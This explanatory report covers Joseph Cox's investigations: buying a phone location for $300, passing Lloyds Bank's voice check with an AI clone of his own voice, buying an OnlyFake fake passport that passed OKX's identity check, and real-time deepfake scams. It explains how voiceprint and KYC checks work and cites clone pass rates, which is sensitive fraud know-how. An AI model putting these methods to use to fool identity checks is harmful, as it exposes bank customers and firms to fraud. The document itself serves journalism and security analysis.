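# Joseph Cox's reporting on AI voice cloning, fraud and AI-enabled surveillance

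## Who Joseph Cox is and how he gathers evidence

Joseph Cox is an investigative journalist who reports on hacking, crime, surveillance and privacy. He worked for years at Motherboard, VICE's technology section, and in August 2023 he and three colleagues founded 404 Media. His stories about artificial intelligence grew out of this work. In 2023 he got past his bank's voice check with a clone of his own voice, which an AI model had produced from recordings of him. In 2024 he exposed OnlyFake, a website that sold images of fake identity documents, and he has since reported on the AI tools that US police and immigration agents use.

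Cox co-founded 404 Media with Jason Koebler, Emanuel Maiberg and Samantha Cole. Koebler had been Motherboard's editor-in-chief, according to *404 Media*, a profile by Ghost, the company whose software runs the site. The independent outlet is owned by its journalists and sells subscriptions, advertising and merchandise.

Cox's book *Dark Wire* (2024) tells how the FBI secretly ran Anom, a technology company whose customers were criminals. He had written exclusive stories about Anom for Motherboard, according to Hachette Book Group's *Joseph Cox* page. He told the podcast Longform that the work meant spending all day talking to drug traffickers.

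### How he works

Cox tries out the techniques he reports on when he can. The best-known example is his bank test, in which he used his own account at Lloyds, a British bank, so he needed no victim or informant. Before publishing, he sent Lloyds the video of the break-in. He told the podcast The Big Story in 2023 that he wanted to give the bank a fair chance to comment on something specific. Such a test is weak evidence on its own because it covers only one customer, one bank and one voice.

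When Cox reports on a criminal trade, he buys from the people in it or gets them to talk. For *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026), he talked to Yuriy Nazarenko, the creator of OnlyFake, who had pleaded guilty and served a year in prison. Nazarenko agreed to talk because Cox had been the first journalist to reveal that the site existed. A convicted forger has obvious reasons to shape his own story, and Cox says he also relied on Nazarenko's lawyer, court records and his own earlier reporting among fraudsters.

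Cox also relies heavily on leaked files. His author page, 404 Media's *Joseph Cox*, lists a story about a hacker who broke into the tracking company Tile, stole customer data and reached its internal tools. Another story used internal data from a scam call centre to show that the scammers ran their operation on software from a company called Voiso. Voiso sells some AI features, but Cox wrote that it was unclear whether the scammers used them. That caveat is useful because a leak can prove that a customer had a product without proving how the customer used it. Readers must also trust the reporter's judgement that the files are genuine. Documents that an agency releases on request mostly avoid that problem, but the agency decides what to black out.

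He also uses his stories to ask for tips. In a 2019 article, he listed his contacts on Signal and Wickr, two encrypted messaging apps, as well as an encrypted chat address and an email address. In the 2026 article, he asks sources to write from a device that does not belong to their employer. One story can bring in sources for the next, which may be part of why he returns to the same subjects for years.

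### The $300 phone location

The clearest example of Cox's whole method predates his AI work and concerns the sale of phone location data. A mobile phone must register with a nearby tower to receive calls, so a carrier always knows roughly where its customers are. Until 2019 the large US carriers sold this location data. T-Mobile supplied it to two wholesalers, LocationSmart and Zumigo, which resold it, sometimes through further middlemen, to firms that offered services such as roadside assistance. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against T-Mobile from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, 75 companies had access. The law required the customer's consent, but T-Mobile left it to the companies that ultimately received the data to obtain it and did not itself check that they had.

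Cox (2019), in *I Gave a Bounty Hunter $300. Then He Located Our Phone*, showed that phone location data could reach bounty hunters, who track down people who have skipped bail. Cox gave one of them a phone number and $300, and got back the location of a T-Mobile phone in New York. The data had come through Zumigo and a company called MicroBilt, which T-Mobile had approved for a different use.

That purchase proved that the data could be bought this way, but it could not show how many people did so or how often. Motherboard used documents to establish the scale. In follow-up stories, it reported that about 250 bounty hunters and related businesses had had access to customer data from AT&T, T-Mobile and Sprint, and that bail bond companies had made tens of thousands of requests through one secret tracking service. In a later talk, Cox said he based the reporting on "leaked documents, sources,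 and first hand experience".

Cox's request for comment had effects before his story ran. T-Mobile first heard about MicroBilt from a Motherboard reporter on January 3, 2019, five days before publication, and Zumigo had cut MicroBilt off by the next day. After publication, the three carriers said they would stop selling location data to third parties altogether. Cox later found private investigators and bounty hunters apparently scamming one another with inaccurate phone locations.

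The story's effect varied by carrier. T-Mobile had already told its wholesalers in October 2018 that their contracts would lapse on March 9, 2019. It stopped sharing data on February 8, so Cox could have hastened the end by a month at most. The evidence that his story mattered is stronger for Sprint, which had relaunched its programme in August 2018 after an earlier scandal and did not know that MicroBilt had its customers' data. Sprint cancelled its contract with Zumigo the month the story appeared and its last remaining contract in May.

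### The fines

Cox's author page also says his work "has triggered hundreds of millions of dollars worth of fines". The page does not list the fines, but the phone-location fines must account for most of them. In April 2024 the FCC fined T-Mobile $80.08 million, Sprint $12.24 million, AT&T just over $57 million and Verizon almost $47 million. These total nearly $200 million, and the FCC had proposed somewhat more than $200 million in 2020, so the amount on Cox's page is about right.

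The word "triggered" is harder to defend. When the FCC (2024) announced the fines, it traced its investigation to a public letter from Senator Ron Wyden and to reports about Securus, a prison-phone company whose location service a Missouri sheriff had abused. The *New York Times* published the Securus story in May 2018, eight months before Cox's story. T-Mobile answered the FCC's first written questions on November 30, 2018, so the inquiry was under way before Cox published his $300 story. Verizon, whose fine made up almost a quarter of the total, is not among the three carriers Cox accused at the top of his 2019 article.

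Cox added evidence that strengthened the case, but other people had started it. The FCC treated each company with access as a separate violation, and set fines of $40,000 for the first day and $2,500 for every day after that. It counted days from thirty days after the Securus report, reasoning that carriers had had time to fix the problem by then. It raised T-Mobile's total by 75 percent and doubled Sprint's because both had kept selling access after highly publicised abuses. MicroBilt was a second public example of the same failure. *Sprint Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (Pan, 2025), the appeals court opinion that upheld the T-Mobile and Sprint fines, cites the *Times* first and then Cox by name.

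The carriers disputed the fines from the beginning. The Record's *Supreme Court rules FCC fines punishing telecom giants for sharing location data* quotes an AT&T spokesperson as saying the FCC was unfairly holding the company responsible for another firm's breach of contract. Verizon said one bad actor had accessed information about a very small number of customers. In court, T-Mobile and Sprint did not deny the facts but argued that they did not amount to a violation, and that the companies had a right to a jury.

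The carriers all paid their fines first and then sued, with different results. One appeals court threw out AT&T's fine, while others upheld Verizon's and T-Mobile's. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), decided on June 4, eight of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with the FCC. They held that an FCC fine of this kind creates no obligation to pay. If a company refuses, the government must sue and prove its case to a jury from scratch, so the FCC does not need a jury itself. The carriers had therefore paid almost $200 million before anyone could force them to, and they wanted it back. Chief Justice John Roberts declined to say whether they should get it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Fine Powers*.

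So far, none of the carriers has won a refund. The Supreme Court refused in August 2026 to reopen Verizon's case (Betz, 2026, *Supreme Court rejects Verizon effort to get $46.9M FCC fine refund*). On December 7 it denied T-Mobile's request to pursue a $92 million refund (Neenan, 2026, *Supreme Court Denies T-Mobile Request to Pursue FCC Fine Refund*). AT&T's $57 million is still in dispute. The FCC opposes a refund (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Not Interested in $57 Million Refund for AT&T*), and the Fifth Circuit appeals court will hear the argument on February 2, 2027.

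### How a machine matches a voice or a face

Cox's AI stories keep running into one kind of technology, the biometric system, which recognises people by their bodies or voices. Such a system turns a recording or a photograph into a list of numbers. A bank that checks voices stores one such list for each customer, a voiceprint. When somebody calls, the software makes a new list from the call and computes a similarity score between the two. One common score treats the lists as vectors *a* and *b* and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

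*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The closer *s* is to 1, the more alike the voices are. The system accepts the caller if *s* reaches a set value called the match threshold.

Any choice of threshold will produce some errors. Suppose a customer with a cold calls her bank and scores 0.78, while her sister, pretending to be her, scores 0.81. A threshold of 0.75 admits both women. Admitting the sister is a false match, which means the system accepts or names the wrong person. A threshold of 0.85 rejects both. No threshold admits only the customer, because her sister scored higher. Across many callers, raising the threshold reduces false matches but rejects more genuine users, so a bank that mainly wants to avoid complaints will set it lower than one that mainly wants to prevent fraud.

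If a vendor measures false matches by playing other people's ordinary voices to the system, the published error rate is a poor guide to how often the system would accept a cloned voice, because a clone imitates the features the system compares.

When a bank checks whether a caller is the customer she claims to be, its software makes a single, one-to-one comparison. Police trying to identify an unknown person from a photograph run a one-to-many search, in which the software compares the photograph with every face in a database, and each comparison is another chance of error.

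An invented example shows how fast that adds up. Suppose a face recognition system has a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000. Used one-to-one, it would wrongly accept one impostor in 100,000, which most banks would be happy with. Now use the same system, at the same threshold, to search one million faces:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 expected false matches

If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is above 99.99 percent. If the wanted person is in the database, the officer may see the right face among about ten wrong ones. If the person isn't there, every match is wrong, and the scores may not reveal this. A stricter threshold would shorten the list but miss more of the people who are in the database. Some systems return the closest faces regardless of score, so their searches always return someone.

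### Identity checks, plate readers and records

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges must verify their customers' identities, partly to prevent money laundering. Many firms do these "know your customer" (KYC) checks online from a photograph of a passport or driver's licence, so a convincing picture of a fake one is worth money.

An automatic license plate reader (ALPR) is a camera system that records passing vehicles and their plates in a database that police can search. Over months, these records can show where a driver sleeps, works and worships.

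A public-records request is a legal demand for government documents. US federal requests are called FOIA requests, after the Freedom of Information Act, and the states have their own laws. Cox has written about an Ohio police department that disclosed too much in response to a records request, giving a stranger the precise movements of a particular car.

Reporters can also use these requests to ask for audit logs, which record who searched a system, when, and for what stated reason. The stated reason may not be the real one. Securus, the prison-phone company, required officers to upload a legal document before it would locate a phone. The Missouri sheriff uploaded a document for each of his thousands of searches, but these included his health insurance policy, his car insurance policy and pages from a training manual.

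## Testing his own bank account with a cloned voice

In February 2023 Cox phoned Lloyds Bank and answered its automated questions by playing clips of an AI clone of his voice from his laptop. The clone passed the bank's voice check, called Voice ID, and got him into his account. He described the test for Motherboard in *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (Vice, 2023).

### The test

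Cox spent a few weeks trying voice cloning services, most of which struggled with his British accent. ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, handled it well. He recorded himself reading about five minutes of Europe's data protection law and uploaded the recording to ElevenLabs' free service. Soon after, he had a synthetic voice that would speak whatever he typed.

Cox's first several attempts failed because the bank's system could not authenticate the voice, and he adjusted the clone to make its rhythm more natural. On the call that worked, he played a clip saying "check my balance", typed in his date of birth, and played a second clip saying "my voice is my password". After a few seconds, he could see his balances and a list of recent transactions and transfers. He did not report trying to move any money.

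Cox wrote that a fraudster would also need the victim's date of birth, which is often easy to find. But a date of birth does not identify one customer among millions, so the bank must have had another way of knowing whose account to open, most likely the number Cox was calling from. Cox does not say whether he used his registered phone. If he did, a thief might also need to steal that phone or fake its number.

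### What one break-in can prove

The test proved that a cloned voice could pass Voice ID, but it did not measure how often one would. Cox made a clean recording of his own voice for the test, while a thief has to use whatever audio he can find. Cox also said only that the clone failed "multiple times," which could mean three or thirty.

The number matters because a weak attack becomes a strong one if the bank allows enough tries. Suppose a clone has a 10 percent chance of passing on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

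1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65 percent. If the bank cuts the caller off after three tries, the chance falls to about 27 percent. Real tries are not independent: playing the same clip again would probably earn much the same score, while an attacker who improves the clone between calls, as Cox did, should do better than this sum suggests. Whatever limit Lloyds had in 2023, it did not stop Cox.

### The replies

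Lloyds did not dispute the break-in in its statement. It called Voice ID "optional", said it was more secure than "traditional knowledge-based authentication methods" such as security questions, and pointed to its "layered approach" to fraud. That approach is a fair response to the concern that someone could empty an account with a cloned voice, which Cox had not shown, but a weaker response to his test, in which he had used a clone to get in and read his transactions.

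Lloyds also said it was deploying countermeasures against synthetic voices and had not seen one used to defraud its customers. This is weak reassurance, because when a clone passes the check, the bank's records presumably show an ordinary login, and nobody investigates unless the customer notices something wrong. Lloyds credited Voice ID with a significant dip in phone-banking fraud, but the Vice article gives no figures.

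At the time, Lloyds told customers on its website that a voice is "like your fingerprint and unique to you", though a unique voice can still be easy to copy.

Cox warned that US banks might have the same problem. TD Bank, Chase and Wells Fargo advertised similar systems, and none of them responded when he asked whether they had seen such attacks and what they were doing about them. He had not tested their systems, so he based this warning on their similarity to Lloyds' system. He also sent his video to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, which replied that companies were "on notice that they'll be held accountable for shoddy practices" but did not say that relying on voice checks was one of those practices.

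Rachel Tobac, who runs the firm SocialProof Security, went further than Cox. She told organisations to replace voice authentication as soon as possible with a secure method such as multi-factor authentication, which requires at least two separate proofs of identity. Cox conceded that fraud with synthetic voices was rare, and that most customers were probably better off with voice ID if it protected them from other frauds such as phishing. He thought this might not hold for public figures, who have a lot of clear audio online. Tobac was advising organisations such as banks, which can choose a better method than either voice ID or security questions, while Cox was considering customers, who can choose only from what their bank offers.

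ElevenLabs did not answer Cox's repeated requests for comment. He had already covered abuse of its software early that year. Users of the message board 4chan had made cloned celebrities say racist and transphobic things, including a fake Emma Watson reading *Mein Kampf*. Trolls had then used AI voices on Twitter to read out voice actors' home addresses. After the celebrity clips, ElevenLabs asked publicly whether it should require identification or payment details. In a statement Cox quoted, co-founder Mati Staniszewski later said that new safeguards were "already rapidly reducing instances of misuse". Cox made his clone without giving identification or payment details, but he noted that his account might predate the new measures, so his test is weak evidence of whether they worked.

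Cox had to correct the article because ElevenLabs' software had not been used to read out the voice actors' addresses, though the same attackers had used it. The attackers claimed to have used it for the doxing (publishing someone's private details), but ElevenLabs said they had made only one other clip with it, which contained no addresses. The mistake was unfair to ElevenLabs but does not affect the bank test.

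### Other journalists try it

A Guardian Australia journalist repeated the experiment in March 2023 on Centrelink, the Australian welfare service. He got into his own account with a cloned voice and his customer reference number, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 523*. He needed four minutes of audio to clone his voice, and Centrelink's voice check came from Nuance, which Microsoft owns (Cyber Daily, *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*).

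The next month, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist tested one of the banks that had not answered Cox. In *I Cloned Myself With AI. She Fooled My Bank and My Family*, Stern (2023) used ElevenLabs to clone her voice from about 90 minutes of old videos, and the clone passed the voice check on her Chase credit card. Unlike Cox, she also compared the clone with a human mimic. When her video intern phoned and did his best impression of her, the system asked him for further verification. One call by an amateur is weak evidence, but it suggests that the check did not accept every caller.

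This time Chase replied, saying that voice was one of several tools and that customers had to provide more information to complete a transaction. Staniszewski also responded for ElevenLabs, telling Stern that only paid accounts could now clone voices, so the company could trace misuse to an account holder. However, prices started at $5 a month, and Stern only had to click a button to confirm that she had permission to use the recordings.

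The BBC's Shari Vahl did the test on two British banks in late 2024. For *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* (Vahl), an expert cloned her voice from a radio interview, the kind of recording a stranger could get. The clone passed at Santander and at Halifax, which belongs to the same group as Lloyds. Vahl first used studio speakers, but an iPad at her kitchen table also worked. MoneySavingExpert (2019) had reported Santander's claim that its system was too sophisticated to be fooled by a recording of the customer's voice. The system still accepted speech from a loudspeaker, although a clone is not quite a recording of the customer.

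Vahl called from her registered number, which Santander's system recognised. She pointed out that a criminal would have had to steal her phone and keep it unlocked. Santander said it had seen no fraud as a result of voice ID. Halifax sent a statement that closely matched the one Lloyds had given Cox nearly two years before. Vahl said a thief can use what he sees in an account even if he cannot move money from it. A woman had told her programme that she believed a caller was from her bank because he knew about her transactions.

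Four journalists, including Cox, had now passed voice checks at five institutions. All cloned their own voices to enter their own accounts. A reporter would have much less reason to publish a failed attempt, so the published successes are a poor guide to the success rate.

### The Senate asks the banks

After Cox's article, Sherrod Brown, chair of the US Senate Banking Committee, wrote in May 2023 to JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley, Charles Schwab and TD Bank (Vice, *Senator Asks Big Banks How They're Going to Stop AI Cloned Voices*). He asked what a caller could reach after passing the voice check and how each bank was dealing with the threat from AI. In the letter to TD Bank, Brown cited Cox's test and then Stern's (Senate Banking Committee, 2023). He wrote that the clips let the journalist "easily access a bank account", which leaves out all the failed calls.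 He also noted that fraudsters did not need AI, since a BBC reporter's twin brother had fooled HSBC's voice check in 2017 by imitating him.

The banks had two weeks to reply. In July, Brown and three other senators told the CFPB that the answers showed no "uniform and robust approach" to AI-driven threats, and asked it to review the risks and act. Their letter, also from the Senate Banking Committee (2023), does not name the weaker banks or quote any of the answers, so the public could not learn from it which customers had reason to worry.

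### How often clones pass

For *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), Hong, Jiang and colleagues cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source tools, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. They tested the clones against a speaker-verification model whose match threshold they had set to wrongly accept only one in 10,000 ordinary impostors.

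| Cloning tool | Average similarity score | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RVC | 0.558 | 43.1% |
| GPT-SoVITS | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| Bert-VITS2 | 0.679 | 82.7% |

Two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the best clones were well inside the normal range. The strict threshold still let many clones through. A limit of three tries would not help much, because if the tries were independent, a clone with RVC's 43.1 percent chance of passing would get through about 82 percent of the time.

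These rates do not apply directly to Lloyds. Hong and colleagues mention "commercial" systems in their abstract, but their experiment used a model they had trained themselves. A bank may use better software and may also check the caller's phone number.

Kamel, Sood and colleagues go further in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), writing that deployed systems, including some used in banking, are already vulnerable to the newest cloning methods. Their evidence includes an 82.7 percent pass rate for Bert-VITS2, but this almost certainly comes from the same experiment, so it should not count as a second confirmation. They also note that the experiment did little to test the distortion sound picks up in real channels, such as a loudspeaker and a phone line. The journalists' tests help fill this gap because their clones worked over real phone calls.

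Banks could add a second program that checks calls for signs of synthetic speech. Lloyds never told Cox what its countermeasures were, but this is an obvious candidate. The best detector that Hong and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 0.83 percent against the three tools used to train it, meaning that at one setting it missed 0.83 percent of clones and rejected the same share of real people. Against eight newer speech systems that were not used in its training, the rate rose to 24.84 percent. A bank using the detector at that setting would reject about a quarter of its genuine callers and admit about a quarter of the clones. Background noise also made the detector much less accurate, though training it on noisy audio restored most of the lost accuracy.

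Two of the researchers work for WeBank, a Chinese online bank. Much as Tobac had in 2023, the team concluded that a voiceprint alone is unlikely to protect an account reliably and that banks should combine it with other checks.

### Whether criminals do this

It is much harder to find good evidence that criminals have beaten voiceprint systems than evidence that they could. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions grew about twentyfold in 2024 and about one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. Flagged calls are not proven frauds, and neither figure separates clones that fooled software from clones that fooled staff. The journal's main example is a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a call from a fake chief financial officer.

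The largest recent case is also of that kind. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. It asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller using a clone of a senior lawyer's voice then confirmed the request, and Molesini told his finance department to send the money. The fraudsters took €95 million, according to two unnamed sources cited in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). The sources said that about €53 million had been recovered and some €36 million was still missing, which leaves around €6 million unexplained. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

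The clone in the Fideuram fraud deceived a person, Molesini, so the case is not an example of the attack Cox tested. Reuters does not mention a voiceprint check, and Molesini could have made the same mistake at a bank that had never used one. The case does show that criminals can get convincing clones and will use them for large sums.

### Voice ID today

On November 2, 2026, Lloyds Bank was still asking customers on its *Voice ID* page to use the phrase "My voice is my password". It told them that because a voice is unique, "only you will be able to access your bank account information" with it, a claim Cox had disproved more than three years earlier. Lloyds advises people who speak through a synthesiser not to enrol, but the reason it gives is that some of these machines share a voice. If the voice check fails, the caller can answer security questions instead, so someone with a poor clone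 and good personal information gets a second chance.

Other institutions have kept the technology. Bank of Scotland, a sister bank of Lloyds, offered the same service in July 2026 (Bank of Scotland, *Voice ID*), and Centrelink was still enrolling callers in March (Services Australia, *Create your voiceprint*). Bank of Ireland announced a new voice system in May 2024, after the first three journalists had published their results (Biometric Update, *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*).

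However, some of the large suppliers are leaving the market. Amazon stopped taking new customers for its Voice ID product in May 2025 (Biometric Update, *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025)) and scheduled the end of support for May 20, 2026. Google has also left, and Microsoft is retreating, according to CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*. Cloning may not be the reason, since CX Today describes a niche business that many call centres avoid because of its cost and privacy law.

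Customers are unlikely to find out how well their own bank's voice check works. When a Halifax customer complained that the bank would not tell him why he couldn't use voice recognition, the ombudsman sided with Halifax (Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN 6253088*). The ombudsman did not think it unreasonable for a bank to refuse to discuss its security systems with customers.

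## Buying and testing fake IDs from OnlyFake

OnlyFake sold pictures of fake identity documents for $15 each. In February 2024 Cox used it to make two, and he passed the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, with one of them. He published the results in the 404 Media article *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs*, with support from The Capitol Forum, an investigative news company. Unlike the Lloyds test, in which Cox had used his own account, this one involved paying a criminal business and signing up as a fictitious man.

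### The two IDs

The first picture showed a California driver's licence with a name, address, signature and expiry date that Cox had chosen. It looked as if somebody had put the card on a fluffy carpet and photographed it, which is the kind of snapshot many websites ask for.

The second was a British passport, according to PetaPixel's *‘OnlyFake’ is Pumping Out Hyper-Realistic Fake IDs, Photos Included*. The name on it was David Creeks, according to Lock and Code, a security podcast that interviewed Cox. Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs* reports that OKX accepted the passport on the first try.

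Like the Lloyds test, this single success doesn't show how often the fake IDs pass. OnlyFake's advertising suggested that they often did. *Chasing OnlyFake* (Indra, 2025), an investigation for the fraud-detection company Resistant AI, counted more than 50 companies whose checks the site's customers had supposedly beaten. But the seller chose which successes to post, and had earlier given away documents in return for reviews. OKX was among the companies that users named, according to CryptoRank, so Cox independently confirmed one claim on a list that there was little reason to trust.

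### What a picture can prove

When a new customer sends a picture of her ID for a KYC check, software, sometimes with a human reviewer, can test whether the document has the layout, lettering and visible security features of a real one. It can also test whether the details on the document are consistent. For example, a passport has a block of code at the bottom that repeats the holder's details and adds a few digits calculated from them. If a forger changes the printed date of birth but not the code, the two won't match.

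A program that fills in the whole document from one set of details won't make that mistake. The formula for the extra digits is public because the digits are meant to catch misreadings. A good fake can therefore pass both tests, so passing them doesn't prove that a government issued the document.

Most modern passports contain a chip that stores the holder's details and photograph along with a digital signature. The issuing state makes the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. If a forger changes even one letter of the name, the signature no longer matches, and he cannot make a new one without the secret key. A customer can read the chip by holding her phone against the passport, but a picture of a passport has no chip. Ordinary US driver's licences don't have one either, so a company that wants customers who have only a licence must offer them another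 way to prove their identity, and fraudsters will use it.

In a live selfie check, the customer films her face, and the software compares it with the portrait on the document and looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera. This helps against a thief who has a picture of somebody else's passport. It helps less against OnlyFake's customers, who could upload their own photographs so that the face on the fake ID matched the face on camera. Even then, a fraudster has to show his face, and he can't easily use it to open 500 accounts under 500 names. OnlyFake's owner told 404 Media that he planned to add a selfie generator, which could help customers get around this obstacle.

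Companies that sell identity checks have warned that systems relying on uploaded images are especially vulnerable, according to Hoodline (2026). They are right, though they also profit from selling stronger checks.

### OKX and Jumio respond

OKX told Benzinga that it "strongly denies" condoning or disregarding fraud and that it was investigating with its external partner. The company called the use of fake IDs an industry-wide issue. That is probably true, but it does not explain why this passport got through.

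The partner was Jumio, which supplied OKX with identity checks. Accounts of its reply differ. Jumio's chief technology officer, Stuart Wells, blamed OKX's infrastructure, according to Biometric Update's *A big-box retail version of synthetic ID has shaken some*, but Jumio declined to comment on OKX's procedures, according to crypto.news' *Crypto exchange OKX accepts fake IDs for registering, report says*. In the part of the statement that CryptoRank quotes, Wells praises Jumio's phone and webcam scanning tools for letting security teams "cross-check against trusted sources" and does not criticise OKX. Perhaps he meant to imply that OKX had not used these tools. Either way, customers could not tell which company's part of the check had failed.

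Former employees later said that OKX tightened its checks after the test, according to *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of Cox's 2026 interview with OnlyFake's creator, Yuriy Nazarenko. This is the best evidence that the story improved anyone's security, though it would be stronger with a second test or details of what OKX changed.

### How much of OnlyFake was AI

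OnlyFake advertised "neural networks". Cox had good reason to keep the phrase in quotation marks in his headline, because his outlet, 404 Media, could not verify that the site used AI at all, according to PetaPixel. The outlet compared several of the pictures and found different IDs on the same distinctive background, which appeared to be a real photograph. A video advertising the site said that its stock portraits were not AI-generated.

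Nazarenko told Cox that he began by editing passports by hand in Photoshop, sometimes for more than 12 hours straight, and that one good fake could take a week. He said he then made reusable templates, and after that a website that filled them in automatically with the customer's details. He added generative AI later, when it became mainstream. According to Antipov's summary, the team used neural networks to generate faces and backgrounds. That fits poorly with the repeated backgrounds of February 2024, unless the AI backgrounds came afterwards or were used alongside the photographs.

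Indra had pieced together much the same history almost two years before the interview, by tracing forum posts and archived web pages. By 2021, the business was selling templates from sites with "passport" and "cloud" in their names. It registered the OnlyFake domain in February 2022 and launched "Generator 3.0", whose marketing mentioned AI, in 2023. Indra found "very little evidence" of AI in the documents and thought its use was probably limited to portraits and signatures. This finding is more credible because Resistant AI has no obvious reason to play down the threat from AI.

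Other sources were less careful about claiming that OnlyFake used AI. The OECD's incident monitor stated in *AI-Generated Fake IDs Bypass Crypto Exchange KYC Checks* (2024) that the service "uses neural networks". After Nazarenko's guilty plea, eSecurity Planet's *Operator of AI Fake ID Platform Pleads Guilty* attributed to prosecutors the view that AI had made the operation possible at scale. But the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York did not mention AI in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (2026), which described "digital fake" IDs and a menu for ordering them.

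Cox now calls Nazarenko an "AI fraud kingpin", without the quotation marks he used in 2024. The earlier wording fits the evidence better. OKX's check failed whatever software made the passport, but the wording matters to anyone counting AI crimes, because most of what made OnlyFake fast and cheap was ordinary form-filling.

### How many fakes it sold

OnlyFake claimed that its generators could make up to 20,000 documents a day. Prosecutors put its total output from 2021 to 2024 at "at least approximately 10,000", half the claimed capacity for a single day. The figures do not strictly conflict, because the prosecutors gave a minimum and OnlyFake may not have run at capacity.

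The prosecutors' minimum is probably far too low, though. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the proceeds of the site, and 10,000 documents at $15 would have brought in only $150,000. Indra lists the bulk prices, from which it is possible to work out how many documents $1.2 million would buy:

| Package | Price | Price per document | Documents for $1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 | $15.00 | 80,000 |
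| 10 | $99 | $9.90 | about 121,000 |
| 50 | $249 | $4.98 | about 241,000 |
| 150 | $499 | $3.33 | about 361,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,500 | $1.50 | 800,000 |

These numbers are rough because the business also sold templates and charged differently before 2023. But even 800,000 documents over three years would be about 730 a day, far fewer than 20,000.

At the bulk price of $1.50 each, the fakes also don't need to be very good. If only one in twenty gets past an exchange, a verified account still costs the fraudster about $30, provided the exchange does not notice the nineteen failures.

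### What followed the story

OnlyFake went offline the day after the article appeared. Nazarenko later told Cox (2026), in *An AI Fraud Kingpin’s Confessions*, that he had panicked, destroyed his laptop and emails, and bought a new phone. The story's effect was not entirely welcome, because the laptop and emails might have helped investigators identify his customers.

The shutdown did not last. Indra found an archived copy of the working site from April 13, 2024, and advertising on forums and the messaging app Telegram had never really stopped. In May and June, undercover FBI agents bought five documents, including a US passport and a Social Security card. The site's disclaimer allowed customers to use its products only "as a joke for friends", but Frank on Fraud, citing the indictment, reports that a customer service worker gave one agent tips on getting the fakes past crypto exchanges.

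Romania extradited Nazarenko to the United States in September 2025. On February 26, 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit fraud with identification documents, which carries up to 15 years in prison. In June a judge in Manhattan sentenced him to the year he had already spent in jail, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. Immigration authorities then held him for another two months, Antipov writes, and deported him in August. He has since moved to Thailand, where he is developing an app for finding events.

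Cox's article may well have started the investigation that led to the arrest, or raised its priority, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell. Frank on Fraud says the FBI heard about Nazarenko after the article, and the dates fit, since agents began making purchases three months later. But the FBI had other ways to find OnlyFake. The site had advertised on dozens of forums for years, and its teaser video for Generator 3.0, posted in January 2023, eventually drew almost 95,000 views. Nazarenko was also easy to trace because, according to Antipov, he cashed out his cryptocurrency through an exchange account in his own name.

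### North Korean customers and rival sellers

United Nations experts also contacted OnlyFake in February 2024, the month of Cox's story. According to Antipov, their letter said that North Korean IT workers had used the site to get fake passports and driver's licences. The workers could use these to register on freelance marketplaces, social networks and payment services and get hired under false names. Nazarenko refused to hand over the information the experts wanted.

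The claim is plausible. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Nisos infiltrated one such group, which used AI in job interviews and a "laptop farm". A laptop farm is a place in the US where someone keeps employers' computers running so that the workers seem to be in the country. But the public can't learn from the letter how many North Koreans bought from OnlyFake, or whether any got a job because of it.

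Cox credits OnlyFake with inspiring copycats, some of which the FBI later shut down. The site was only part of the market, though, so its influence is easy to overstate. Indra found numerous template sellers with larger catalogues or more visitors. The U.S. Department of Justice has charged Zahid Hasan, a Bangladeshi man, with selling digital templates of US documents from at least 2021, about when OnlyFake's predecessor was starting out. A passport template cost $12. One of his sites took in more than $2.9 million, and his three marketplaces had just over 1,400 customers between them, according to Biometric Update. If the charges are true, Hasan made more than twice as much as Nazarenko, with cheaper products and much less publicity. Customers of the $2.9 million site must have spent around $2,000 or more on average, which suggests people were buying in bulk.

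### Changing faces on a live call

Live selfies have a different weakness, real-time deepfakes, which Cox has covered since at least April 2025. In 404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here*, he described a video of a young man using software to appear on a live Skype call as an older white man with a greying beard. The young man was charming an elderly woman, probably for a romance scam. Cox had obtained "a bunch of videos" of scammers at work, according to the 404 Media podcast episode *Meta's AI Chat Bots Are a Disaster*. They show that the technique worked on some people, but not how often it failed, since scammers have little reason to keep recordings of failed calls.

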